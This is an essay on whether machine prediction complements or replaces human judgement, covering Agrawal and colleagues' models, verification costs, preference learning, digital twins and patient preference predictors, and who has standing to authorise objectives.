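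| Chance of an answer each year (λ) | Effective quality (λ̂) | Payoff without a forecast | Payoff with a perfect forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 6 | 6.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 6.25 | 7.27 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 6.65 | 7.74 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 6.88 | 7.91 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The value of the forecast rises with the speed of judgement until λ̂ reaches about 0.97, so prediction and judgement are complements up to that point. The value then falls slightly as judgement gets faster still, which makes the two substitutes at the margin, although the council still does best with both. Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result as showing that the two are generally complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. That is a little misleading, because they become substitutes when judgement is very easy.

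A forecast saves the council from thinking about a future that will not happen. The council needs to judge only the case that is coming, whereas without a forecast it might have to judge both the wet case and the dry case. A slow council gains a lot from this, unless it is so slow that judging is pointless. A very quick council could have considered both cases anyway, so the forecast saves it less.

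The saving could be much larger in a decision with a hundred possible states, because a perfect forecast would leave only one to judge. But real machines predict some states well and others hardly at all. In the paper's version with many states, judgement is worth using only in the states that the machine can identify, and the decider takes the safe option in the rest. Judgement therefore becomes useful in each new state that the machine learns to identify. If the world becomes more complicated while the machine stays the same, both prediction and judgement lose value.

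### Judgement written in advance

Someone who knows the best action in every situation can write it down and leave the rest to a machine. This is codified judgement, and the town council in the earlier example used it when it set the probability that would trigger an evacuation order. Agrawal and colleagues explain self-driving cars in the same way. People could already say fairly easily what a car should do in most situations, but the car couldn't identify which situation it was in until prediction improved.

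Even if only people can judge, the effect of better prediction on human work is hard to foresee, because firms can program people's judgements into machines. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, because people have already learned what to do in them. Machines may also handle the rarest and most obscure ones, where people know nothing better than a default, which a machine can also follow. People would judge the situations in between. Better prediction brings some new situations into that middle range, but it also lets firms study how people judge them and program the answers.

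The worked model leaves out this kind of learning. It assumes that the decider loses what they learned about payoffs after each decision, and so has to make the same judgement again each time. Without that assumption, a bank might need a person only once to work out the cost of refusing a certain kind of customer, and could then apply the answer to millions of transactions. That judgement would be extremely valuable but might require very few people.

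### Some judgement gains and some loses

The same forecast can make some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less valuable. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) distinguish the ability to notice hidden opportunities from the ability to notice hidden costs. Suppose a good state and a bad state are equally likely. A risky venture pays 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and the safe alternative pays 6 in both. Sometimes the venture has either a hidden opportunity, which adds 5 to its payoff in the good state, or a hidden cost, which subtracts 5 from it. The two are equally likely.

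Suppose an investor can choose between a safe action that pays 6 and a venture that, without a forecast, is worth 5 on average. She chooses the safe action. If she notices a hidden opportunity that raises the venture's average value to 7.5, she takes the venture instead and gains 1.5. Noticing a hidden cost doesn't help her, because she was going to refuse the venture anyway. With a perfect forecast of the good state, she takes the venture by default, so noticing an opportunity no longer changes her choice. Noticing a cost now helps, because she switches to the safe action and receives 6 instead of the 5 she would get from the venture.

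Better prediction therefore makes it more valuable to see what is wrong with an attractive plan and less valuable to see what is good about a doubtful one. For someone equally able to do both, the total value of judgement can fall. With these numbers, perfect prediction reduces it by two-thirds for the investor, because noticing a cost gains her less than noticing an opportunity did, and matters only in the good state. Agrawal and colleagues show that this all-round judgement complements prediction only when S − r is more than twice R − S, so the risky option must lose much more in the bad state than it gains in the good one, relative to the safe option.

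In the levee example, which had the same three payoffs of 10, 6 and 0, a perfect forecast doubled the value of free judgement. The results differ because the council began with no idea which action suited a known state, while the investor already has a good idea and judges only the exceptions. Many professional decisions are probably more like the investor's. A doctor who is certain of a diagnosis usually knows the standard treatment, and needs judgement mainly to recognise the patient for whom it would be wrong.

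The 2018 paper also considers a person who oversees many kinds of decision and judges each less well as she takes on more. She should concentrate on the kinds where judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, even where her own judgement would have improved the result. If those kinds become more common, she should concentrate on even fewer. So judgement can become more valuable while people use it on a narrower range of decisions.

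Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, extend the argument from prediction to cognitive tools in general. They distinguish the skill of carrying out a task from two kinds of judgement: "opportunity judgment", recognising that something could be improved, and "payoff judgment", knowing what to do in a given situation.

Opportunity judgement always complements the tool in their model. Suppose a designer improves a product step by step, and at each step she sees another possible improvement with probability γ and otherwise stops. If each improvement is worth M, her work is worth γM/(1 − γ) on average. A designer with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a designer with a γ of 0.8 makes four. Software that adds 1 to the value of each improvement therefore adds 1 to the average value of the first designer's work and 4 to the second's.

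The result for payoff judgement is less certain, because people make less effort when they have a better tool. A doctor with an AI diagnostic system may examine patients less carefully. Her knowledge of treatments makes the system more valuable only if her diagnoses still become more accurate overall, as they do in the paper's medical example. At the extreme, a doctor who cannot treat any condition gains nothing from a better diagnosis. The paper adds that realising the benefits may require giving more doctors authority to prescribe, which would change their right to act rather than their knowledge of payoffs.

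So far, little evidence shows whether real workers fit this model. Agrawal and colleagues point to a university debating experiment by Roldán-Monés, in which an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer and improved stronger debaters' credibility, rhetoric and refutation. They interpret clarity as execution and the other three as judgement, but rhetoric could just as well count as execution. In most workplace studies they review, AI helped less skilled workers most. They suggest that this is an early stage, and that differences in judgement will matter more as tools improve.

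They also argue that better tools could make full automation less attractive. An automated system relies on judgement that people specified in advance, so it misses some opportunities that a person would notice. Missing one also means losing any later ones it would have led to. For example, suppose a person sees the next opportunity with probability 0.8 and values each step a tenth less than the one before. A machine that is nine-tenths as likely to see each opportunity, and otherwise just as good, produces 28% less value. As tools improve, the person using them becomes more productive, so an automated system has to produce more to match that person.

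This conclusion depends on the machine's own judgement staying fixed while the tools improve. If the same technical progress also made the machine as perceptive as the person, the penalty would disappear, and the choice would depend on whether the person or the machine did the work better or more cheaply. The 2019 chapter used the bank's fraud decision to introduce judgement, but the 2025 paper cites fraud detection as a success for automation, in an area where the need for judgement was small and stable.

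### If a machine can judge

The judge in the levee calculation need not be a person. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that outside rudimentary experiments there was "no current way for an AI to impute a utility function" belonging to people. They add in a footnote that, insofar as readers take the results to show where people have an advantage over machines, they are assuming that only humans can judge. The claim that prediction complements judgement extends to human workers only under this assumption.

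Suppose the council has a perfect weather forecast, and its hearings have a 50% chance of settling the question each year. Its average payoff is then 7.27, as the table showed. Now suppose that instead of holding hearings it uses a machine that guesses immediately whether residents would like the meadow, and is right six times in seven whichever answer is true. Half the time the machine recommends the meadow, which is then worth 10 × 6/7 = 8.57 on average. The other half it recommends repairing the levee, which is worth 6. The average is 7.29, slightly better than with hearings. The forecast still makes judgement more valuable, as the theory predicts, but the machine now does the judging. It can be less accurate than people and still give a better payoff because it answers immediately.

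The mathematics also gives little reason to think such a machine is impossible. Judgement resolves the council's uncertainty about whether the meadow's payoff is 10 or 0, much as a forecast resolves uncertainty about the weather. Agrawal and colleagues assume that finding out payoffs is not a prediction problem. Researchers have since built systems that infer people's preferences from their choices and ratings, so that premise now needs testing against evidence.

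In the conclusion of their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues recognise that machines might learn judgement too. They say that they have defined judgement negatively, as an intervention that nobody can describe. Whenever a person overrides a machine because of a hidden cost, the override becomes data, and with enough such data the machine might learn to recognise that cost. They list several obstacles. Some events are too rare to learn from, privacy keeps some data out of reach, and workers may sabotage the training of their own replacements. These are serious practical difficulties, but they limit the supply of examples and don't show that a machine given enough examples could not learn. Agrawal and colleagues also admit that their model treats human judgement as accurate, although psychologists have found many biases in it.

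Even if judgement stays human, it may move to different people. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that it was no longer worth training radiologists, because machines would read scans. Agrawal and colleagues ask who would then decide whether a biopsy was worthwhile for a patient with, say, a one-in-three chance of a malignant tumour. It might be a radiologist, another doctor later in the patient's care, or someone in a new job combining radiology and pathology. A radiologist whose main skill was reading scans could therefore lose her job even as judgement became more valuable to the hospital.

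### What becomes scarce next

Several papers published in 2026 accept that machines will take over much of what economists have called judgement, and look for the next scarce input. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, believe it will be verification. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) They argue that as AI systems learn to plan and act for themselves, they acquire the judgement that Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people. The amount of machine work people can check then limits growth, so the paper classifies work by how much it costs to automate and to check.

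| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread widely, since a person can check any of them in seconds. Longer and more consequential tasks take much more checking. The cost of doing such work falls with the price of computing, but the cost of checking it depends on human time, so more work keeps entering the runaway risk zone. A firm may still profit from using the unchecked output, because it keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk.

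They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink. Machines are taking over the routine work through which junior staff learn to recognise bad work, and experts are turning their knowledge into training data for their replacements. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a presentation for a California state senator's public meeting, Wu (2026) reports a 16% relative fall in early-career hiring in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the theory, but it is not yet a shortage of people who can check machines, which would take years to appear.

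Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can judge. In their argument for verification, Catalini and colleagues replace this with a similar assumption, that reliable checking will remain tied to human time. They argue that using AI to check AI gives false confidence because the systems share blind spots. A study by Kohli, cited in Hill's *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), provides some support for this. Nine leading language models from seven model families judged the same test items, and their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth only about two independent votes. However, the study covered one type of language task, and checkers that use different evidence or methods might share fewer errors.

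Hill also describes Judgment Cost Theory, which West and Cosimano proposed in 2026. They treat judgement as accountable action under uncertainty that nobody can remove, and argue that it becomes relatively scarce as prediction becomes cheap. Judgement in this sense is closer to being responsible for a decision than to working out its payoffs. Even if a machine knew every payoff, judgement would stay scarce if a person still had to answer for the choice. But the demand for accountable people would then come from laws and customs, which can change, rather than from limits on what machines can do.

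Lovén, whom Hill also discusses, seems to conclude the opposite, that competent-looking judgement, such as ranking, selecting and certifying, is becoming abundant. Hill thinks these writers disagree less than they appear to, because they are talking about different activities. He distinguishes prediction, evaluation, organisational judgement and authorisation. Organisational judgement means deciding what the criteria should be, what other grounds matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation means deciding whether those grounds are good enough for someone with the right to commit the organisation to do so.

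Under Hill's scheme, part of what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement is evaluation and part is organisational judgement. Once the town has agreed what to count, estimating the cost of a needless evacuation is largely evaluation, which a machine could do cheaply. Deciding whether to count a resident's wish to stay at home is organisational judgement. A machine can score ten thousand plans for expected deaths without settling that question, and if deaths are the wrong criterion, every score will have the same error.

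Hill mainly asks what organisations will do if evaluation becomes very cheap. Jev, the system in his title, comes from the company TypeSafe AI and returns classifications and scores, with probabilities, instead of prose. Its name refers to William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption, because new uses become worthwhile. Hill hypothesises that machine evaluation may follow the same pattern. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, or assess each proposal against twenty criteria instead of three.

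Hill says his hypothesis holds only if there is substantial unmet demand for evaluation and the whole cost of a usable check falls. That cost includes running the model, assembling evidence, setting criteria and dealing with exceptions. The hypothesis would fail if firms learned little from extra checks, if the law restricted automated checking or if people did not trust the results. Hill does not treat TypeSafe's own claims about cost and speed as independent evidence, and he does not claim that organisations have yet responded in the way he describes.

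Cheap evaluation could still create more work for people. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 transactions a month and checks 1,000 of them, of which 50, or 5%, need a person's attention. If it then checks all 10,000 by machine and only 1% need a person, that makes 100 cases, so human review doubles even though a much smaller share of the checked transactions needs it. Hill presents this effect as a deduction that no one has yet confirmed in general, and better automation could reverse it. If the share needing a person fell below 0.5%, the firm would need less human review than before.

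## Whether a machine can learn judgement by predicting it

If people's values show in what they choose and say, a machine with enough records of both could predict what they value. It would then supply the payoffs as well as the probabilities, and the division between machine prediction and human judgement would no longer hold. Agrawal and colleagues assume that working out payoffs is not a prediction problem, but this is hard to reconcile with their own definition of prediction, which covers any use of known information to generate new information. Using a resident's past choices to work out what she would think of a meadow where her street used to be would fit that definition.

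The argument assumes that people's behaviour reveals everything important about their values. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes a version of this as a hypothesis: if the outward results of a mental function are regular enough to learn, then behaviour reveals every necessary part of that function. Zhao thinks that decision-making and the expression of preferences leave clear traces, but that conscious experience and self-awareness may be exceptions. Even so, Zhao does not think accurate prediction is enough to make a machine part of how someone thinks, because the person and the machine must also adapt to each other, and the machine must affect what happens.

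The argument also assumes, usually implicitly, that predicting someone's judgement does the same job as the judgement itself. That could be false even if the predictions were perfect.

### From choices to scores

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. Suppose the flood town asks residents to compare three plans for the nursing home, two at a time: evacuate early, evacuate late, or keep everyone inside. Residents choose early over late evacuation in 75 of 100 comparisons, and late evacuation over staying in 60 of 90. Nobody compares early evacuation with staying.

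A program gives each plan a score r, which engineers call a reward. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns two scores into the probability that a resident will choose plan A over plan B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The program starts with equal scores, which imply a 50% chance of choosing either option in a pair. Residents chose early over late evacuation more than half the time, so the program raises the score for early evacuation relative to the score for late evacuation. It keeps adjusting the scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can use zero as the score for staying.

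| Plan | Score r | exp(r) |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate early | 1.79 | 6 |
| Evacuate late | 0.69 | 2 |
| Stay | 0 | 1 |

These scores reproduce the recorded choices, since 6/(6 + 2) is 75% and 2/(2 + 1) is 67%. They also predict that residents would choose early evacuation over staying 86% of the time (6/(6 + 1)), although the town never asked residents to compare those two options. A language model can learn to score plans from written descriptions, including plans no resident has seen. Developers use this method to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to score answers from the comparisons, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well.

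The scores don't show who chose what. The program would produce the same scores whether every resident picked early evacuation three times in four, or 75 residents always picked it and 25 never did. Those scores may be enough for a town choosing one plan for everybody, but a machine that judges on behalf of a particular person has to predict that person's choices.

### How well machines predict individuals

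Language models did well early on at predicting groups, but individuals have proved much harder to predict. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models given information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article, and put the same questions to the twins. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer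 and the twin's, as a share of the answer scale. For each outcome, they also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with people's, which shows whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
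| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. The 500 answers helped the twins to rank people, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If a government used such twins to find out what citizens value, it would misread poorer and less educated citizens more often.

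Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can look accurate while capturing little about any individual. They compared language models with a rule that predicts the average answer to each question, whoever is answering. The rule did better than the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

They then looked at how far each person's answers differed from the average. Some of this difference is noise that no model could predict, because people answer the same question differently on different days. In one dataset, about two thousand people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in these differences was stable. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but coriander less. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific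 part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. Further training on human answers worsened the result for both models they checked.

A tenth is a poor result for the language model, and better predictions were possible. A simple statistical model explained 15.4% of the variation in departures from the average, compared with 5.3% for the language model, though the statistical model could also learn from other people's answers to the same questions.

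The contrast is sharper for moral choices in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), which used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive a single kidney. The researchers showed language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20. When the models had to name one of the two patients, they were right 51% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and most did little better than they had without the examples. A small decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices scored 77%, and a small neural network scored 82%. So at least some of a person's moral choices are quite predictable, and programs much simpler than the language models predicted them much better. Fitting individuals also helped in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), where adding a component for each person who labelled the moral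 content of tweets improved predictions of their labels by 10.2% on a standard measure.

Language models also have trouble with cases on which people disagree. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved acceptably. They collected as many verdicts from each model as people had given, and compared the shares answering "acceptable". The models matched readers well when nearly all the readers agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the GPT models' share was off by about 34 percentage points on average, usually because they kept giving the same verdict. Tossing a coin for each verdict would have come closer on those dilemmas, but would have been far off where readers agreed. The models also mentioned a narrower range of values in their explanations, with ten values making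 up 82% of all mentions, against 35% for people. Prompting the models with the values people tend to raise on each topic closed much of the gap, so part of the problem seems fixable.

The evidence counts against the claim that current language models can already predict what a particular person would decide. It doesn't show that individual judgement is unpredictable, because the newest models tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger ones have since appeared. The deeper difficulties would remain even if the models improved a great deal.

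### One choice, many possible values

Suppose a widow on the town's lowest street has ignored three of the last four evacuation orders. A machine predicts that she will ignore the next one with a probability of 75%. To learn what she values, it also needs to know how well her choices serve her values. We can add this to the Bradley-Terry formula as a number β, which is high if she reliably picks what she values more and negative if she tends to pick what she values less. If d is the value to her of staying minus the value of leaving,

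P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

| β | d | Chance that she stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 75% |
| −1 | −1.10 | 75% |

In the top row she values her home and mostly acts accordingly. In the middle row she cares half as much about staying but chooses more consistently. In the bottom row she would much rather leave, but she panics when the siren sounds and can't get herself out of the door. The three rows give the same prediction, but they call for different treatment. In the bottom row she would want a neighbour to come and fetch her.

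In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this result. Any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors, and choosing the simplest explanation does not pick out the right one. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any other. One is that a person never makes mistakes and wants exactly what she ends up doing. More data on the same behaviour would not help, because all the explanations already fit it perfectly. The example of the betting residents Anna and Ben raised a similar problem, but the uncertainty was about their beliefs.

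The machine could use other evidence, such as the widow telling her daughter afterwards that she wished she had gone. But that remark is also behaviour, and she may have said it only to end an argument. Somebody has to decide which signs of regret or confusion count as evidence of a mistake. People have the same difficulty with each other, and they deal with it by assuming that others are fairly sensible and want roughly what they themselves would want. A machine could use those assumptions too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives people no permanent advantage. But the result does mean that a machine can't learn values from behaviour alone. The machine also needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and choosing that assumption is partly a value judgement.

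### Preferences that form in the asking

So far we have assumed that the widow has definite values for the machine to find. From the early 1970s onwards, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that people often work out their preferences when asked for them, and that the way they are asked affects the result. In their best-known experiments, people compared a bet that would very probably win a small sum with a bet that had a smaller chance of winning a much larger one. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked what they would sell each bet for, named a higher price for the riskier one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same.

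A machine trained on the choices would infer that these people value the safer bet more, and one trained on the prices would infer the opposite. Each could predict perfectly within its own format. A better machine could predict how each person would answer in either format, but its predictions still wouldn't show which answer to act on.

Moral choices are also somewhat unstable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated some of the pairs. People almost always gave the same answer on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain this, because in the larger of the paper's two studies people had to confirm each choice, and they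 changed it less than 2% of the time. They were less consistent on the pairs they found difficult, as one would expect if they were still making up their minds.

The participants may still have had settled preferences, since mood or tiredness could also change an answer. But these results suggest a limit on prediction. If a person gives the same answer on five days out of six, a machine that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong one day in six. The small neural network's 82% in the other kidney study may therefore be fairly close to the best possible score on hard cases, although the two studies used different people and different pairs.

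For the town, the way people form preferences matters more than the noise. Residents who have never thought about the meadow may form an opinion at a public hearing, after listening to the family who would lose their house. To predict that opinion, a machine would have to predict what everyone would say at the hearing, and somebody would have to choose what kind of hearing to simulate, including who speaks and for how long.

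### Cases unlike the data

Prediction from past choices works best when the next choice resembles them. Ahn and colleagues studied a language model that had received further training on people's answers in 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of the variation in how people's answers differed from the average in those studies, but 0.7% in 40 studies it had not seen. A model without the further training did better on those 40 studies, explaining 1.8%.

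The kidney programs have a stricter limit, because they can use only the characteristics on their list. A program fitted to choices about patients' age, drinking and dependants can't take into account that a patient has already given a kidney to her brother. The town's evacuation plan had the same gap, because nobody considered whether a resident's wish to stay in her own room should count. A language model is more flexible, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about homes, old age and gratitude, and could at least suggest that they matter.

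People also have no ready answer to a new kind of case, and may handle it badly. But when a woman thinks through a new question about her own life, the view she reaches is hers, even if she later regrets it. A machine that answers for her is guessing her view, and the only way to check the guess is to ask her.

### Predicting for patients who cannot decide

In hospitals, people often have to guess what a patient would want because they can't ask her. Suppose an eighty-year-old woman is unconscious after a severe stroke. With a ventilator and a feeding tube, she may live for some years, probably without being able to speak or walk. Some people would want that and others would dread it, so her doctors can't decide on medical grounds.

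She probably has no written instructions. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never write an advance directive, and that those that exist often fail to cover what happens. The decision usually goes to a surrogate, such as a husband or daughter. In many countries the surrogate must use "substituted judgement", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided if she had been able to, and the moral claim that doctors and families should do what she would have decided. A machine might help with the factual question, but however accurate its prediction was, it could not show that the moral claim is correct. Someone could accept the prediction and still think that the patient's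 present interests should come first.

Surrogates are not very good at the factual question. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions about treatment. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. Many surrogates also find the task very distressing.

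*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how the Patient Preference Predictor, proposed by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014, would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, experiences and values, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would find links between these characteristics and treatment choices. When a patient could no longer decide, doctors would enter her characteristics and get a probability that she would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler thought the predictor could be at least as accurate as surrogates are on average.

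That is plausible, because guessing the most common answer works surprisingly well. If 70% of people like the woman in the hospital would refuse the ventilator, a model that predicts refusal for all of them will be right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the surrogates in the 2006 review. But it will be wrong about the other 30%, who would have wanted it, including any whose families knew them well enough to say so.

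Critics object that this fails to respect the patient's autonomy even when the prediction is right. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out the view that a medical decision should follow from the patient's own values, not from statistics about people of her race, age or income. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing a language model trained on material from or about the individual patient, which could include her own writing. If she had written angrily to a friend about how long the doctors kept her sister alive, the model could take that into account.

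Nobody has yet tested this design in full. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a related prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the proposal. The lead of two or three points over the 68% in the older review means little, though, because the prototype and the surrogates were tested on different questions about different people.

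Earp and colleagues also cite a study that used interviews to build digital versions of people, and they give its accuracy as about 85%. This means the digital versions reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Ahn and colleagues show that, in a different dataset, always predicting the average answer scored 93% by the same kind of comparison. A personalised predictor therefore has to beat the average answer before anyone can say it has learned something about the patient, and it should do so for poor patients as well as rich ones.

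Testing a machine's predictions on real patients is difficult. A patient who dies can't say whether the doctors chose correctly, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Earp and colleagues reasonably point out that every method has this problem, including asking the family. They propose asking healthy people about hypothetical treatments and comparing their answers with the predictions of machines and surrogates. They also suggest studying people who are about to lose the ability to decide.

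Starke and Jox also objected that a language model would not understand the reasons behind a patient's preferences as someone who had shared her life would. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what understanding means, and that some preferences don't come from reasoning. The objection is stronger when the patient's reasons bear on a new situation. A daughter may know that her mother feared hospitals because of one terrible month in 1987, and realise that the fear would not apply to treatment at home. A model given letters that explained the fear might make the same connection, but a model that had learned only that she avoided hospitals would not.

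The personalised predictor meets the complaint about statistics fairly well, since it would use the patient's own words. The stricter complaint, that she has not made the decision herself, still applies, as it would if her daughter decided for her. Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with a suggestion that would partly meet it. The model could fill in an advance directive while the patient was still well, and she could correct and approve it. Even if she changed nothing, the directive would then record her own decision.

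### The cancelled election

Suppose a machine predicts perfectly how every citizen would vote in next month's election. The government cancels the election to save money, and the predicted winner takes office. The same laws pass as would have passed after a vote. Most people would be outraged, though it is hard to say who has lost anything.

One reason is that knowing what someone would decide doesn't mean that they have decided it. A surgeon may be certain that the woman in his waiting room would agree to an operation, but he still wrongs her if he sedates her without asking. Even an accurate prediction that she would agree does not give him the permission that her agreement would. Similarly, a man who would have promised to lend his neighbour money has not promised to do so. Theories of legitimate authority differ on whether voters give a government permission in this sense, but on any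 of them, predicting how citizens would vote does not mean that they have voted.

Cancelling the election also removes the process in which people decide how to vote. Some citizens would have changed their minds after a debate or a conversation at work, so the machine has to predict how they would have voted after a campaign that never takes place. If the government cancels every election, citizens have less and less reason to follow politics or argue about it. After thirty years, the machine may be predicting the votes of people who have hardly any political opinions. They could have lost the ability to form them, which they would need if the machine failed.

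The citizens would also find it hard to tell if the machine had failed. In an ordinary election, people from rival parties can watch the count. In the thought experiment the machine is perfect, but the citizens would have to take that on trust, probably from the government it had just put in power. Occasional elections to test the machine would help, though a government that expected to lose one might prefer to rely on the machine.

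Someone who cares only about the outcome can reply that most of these losses come from imperfect machines or from effects on later decisions. With a perfect machine and a single election, the right person governs and nobody has to go out to vote. This reply is weak for a national election, because many people value having a say as well as getting the result, but it is much stronger for decisions where hardly anyone cares about having a say. If the town council uses a prediction of residents' preferences to choose between Tuesday and Thursday for rubbish collection, residents have little to complain about, provided they can object if the prediction is wrong.

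The reply is also strong for the unconscious patient, but for a different reason. The machine took the decision away from citizens who could have voted, whereas the patient can't decide anything, so the predictor replaces only someone else's guess about what she would want. A more accurate guess is better for her. If she wakes up and can answer, the doctors should ask her.

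## Who may authorise an objective

The doctors should ask the stroke patient once she wakes, even if the predictor has never been wrong, because the decision is hers to make. Lawyers and philosophers call this kind of entitlement standing, and authorising an objective is one use of it. Anyone, including a machine, can try to find the best objective, but finding it does not give them standing to authorise it.

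The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a "normative power" as the ability to change people's rights and duties by following a set procedure. A man who promises to drive his neighbour to hospital gives himself a duty to do so. A government that sets a speed limit of 55 gives drivers a duty to keep to it, even if 50 would have been wiser, because the duty depends on who set the limit and how. A doctor's diagnosis, by contrast, gives the patient a reason to believe something, and that reason is only as good as the doctor's evidence.

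An example from the philosopher John Simmons, which Lea Brilmayer later altered, shows the difference between the merit of a proposal and the authority to make it. The chair of a board proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the board has agreed. In Brilmayer's version, a window washer swings in and proposes the same date. Nobody speaks then either, but the board has agreed to nothing. The date is just as convenient as before, but even proof that it was the best date in the year would not turn the board's silence into agreement.

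### A board, a voter and a patient

The directors of a water company must choose between fewer leaks and lower bills as its main aim for the next five years. A machine forecasts that fixing leaks would leave customers and shareholders better off by every standard the directors have mentioned, but they choose lower bills. The shareholders may sack them for it, but until then the staff's aim is lower bills. An engineer who is right about the pipes still exceeds his authority if he quietly moves money into repairing them.

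Residents of a town can vote for its mayor without giving reasons for their choice. A voter who picks a candidate because she likes his voice has as much say as a neighbour who has read both manifestos. Someone from the next town can't vote, however carefully they have reasoned.

A man with cancer refuses chemotherapy that would probably give him two more years, because he wants to spend the summer at home. His doctor thinks he will regret it, and she may be right, even by his own standards. If he understands what he is refusing, she is still not allowed to give him the chemotherapy.

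In all three cases someone else could have found a better aim without being entitled to adopt it. But the three people get their standing in different ways. Nobody gave the patient his say over his own body, and he commits only himself. The directors get their powers from company law and the shareholders, and a legislature could rewrite the law to give those powers to a machine instead. A machine can take over the river engineer's forecasting by getting better at it, but it can get standing only from people, through law, contract or long habit. So people can keep the right to authorise objectives for as long as they choose, though keeping control of what happens may be harder. Whether they should keep that right is a more difficult question.

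### Raz's case for obeying the better judge

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's own will to another's. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is the best-known reason for handing authority to someone who judges better. Under this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the other would follow the reasons that already apply to her better by accepting that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself. A resident of the flood town has good reason to keep her children safe and to avoid pointless nights in a school gym. If she would do both better by obeying evacuation orders than by watching the river, the thesis implies that the orders bind her.

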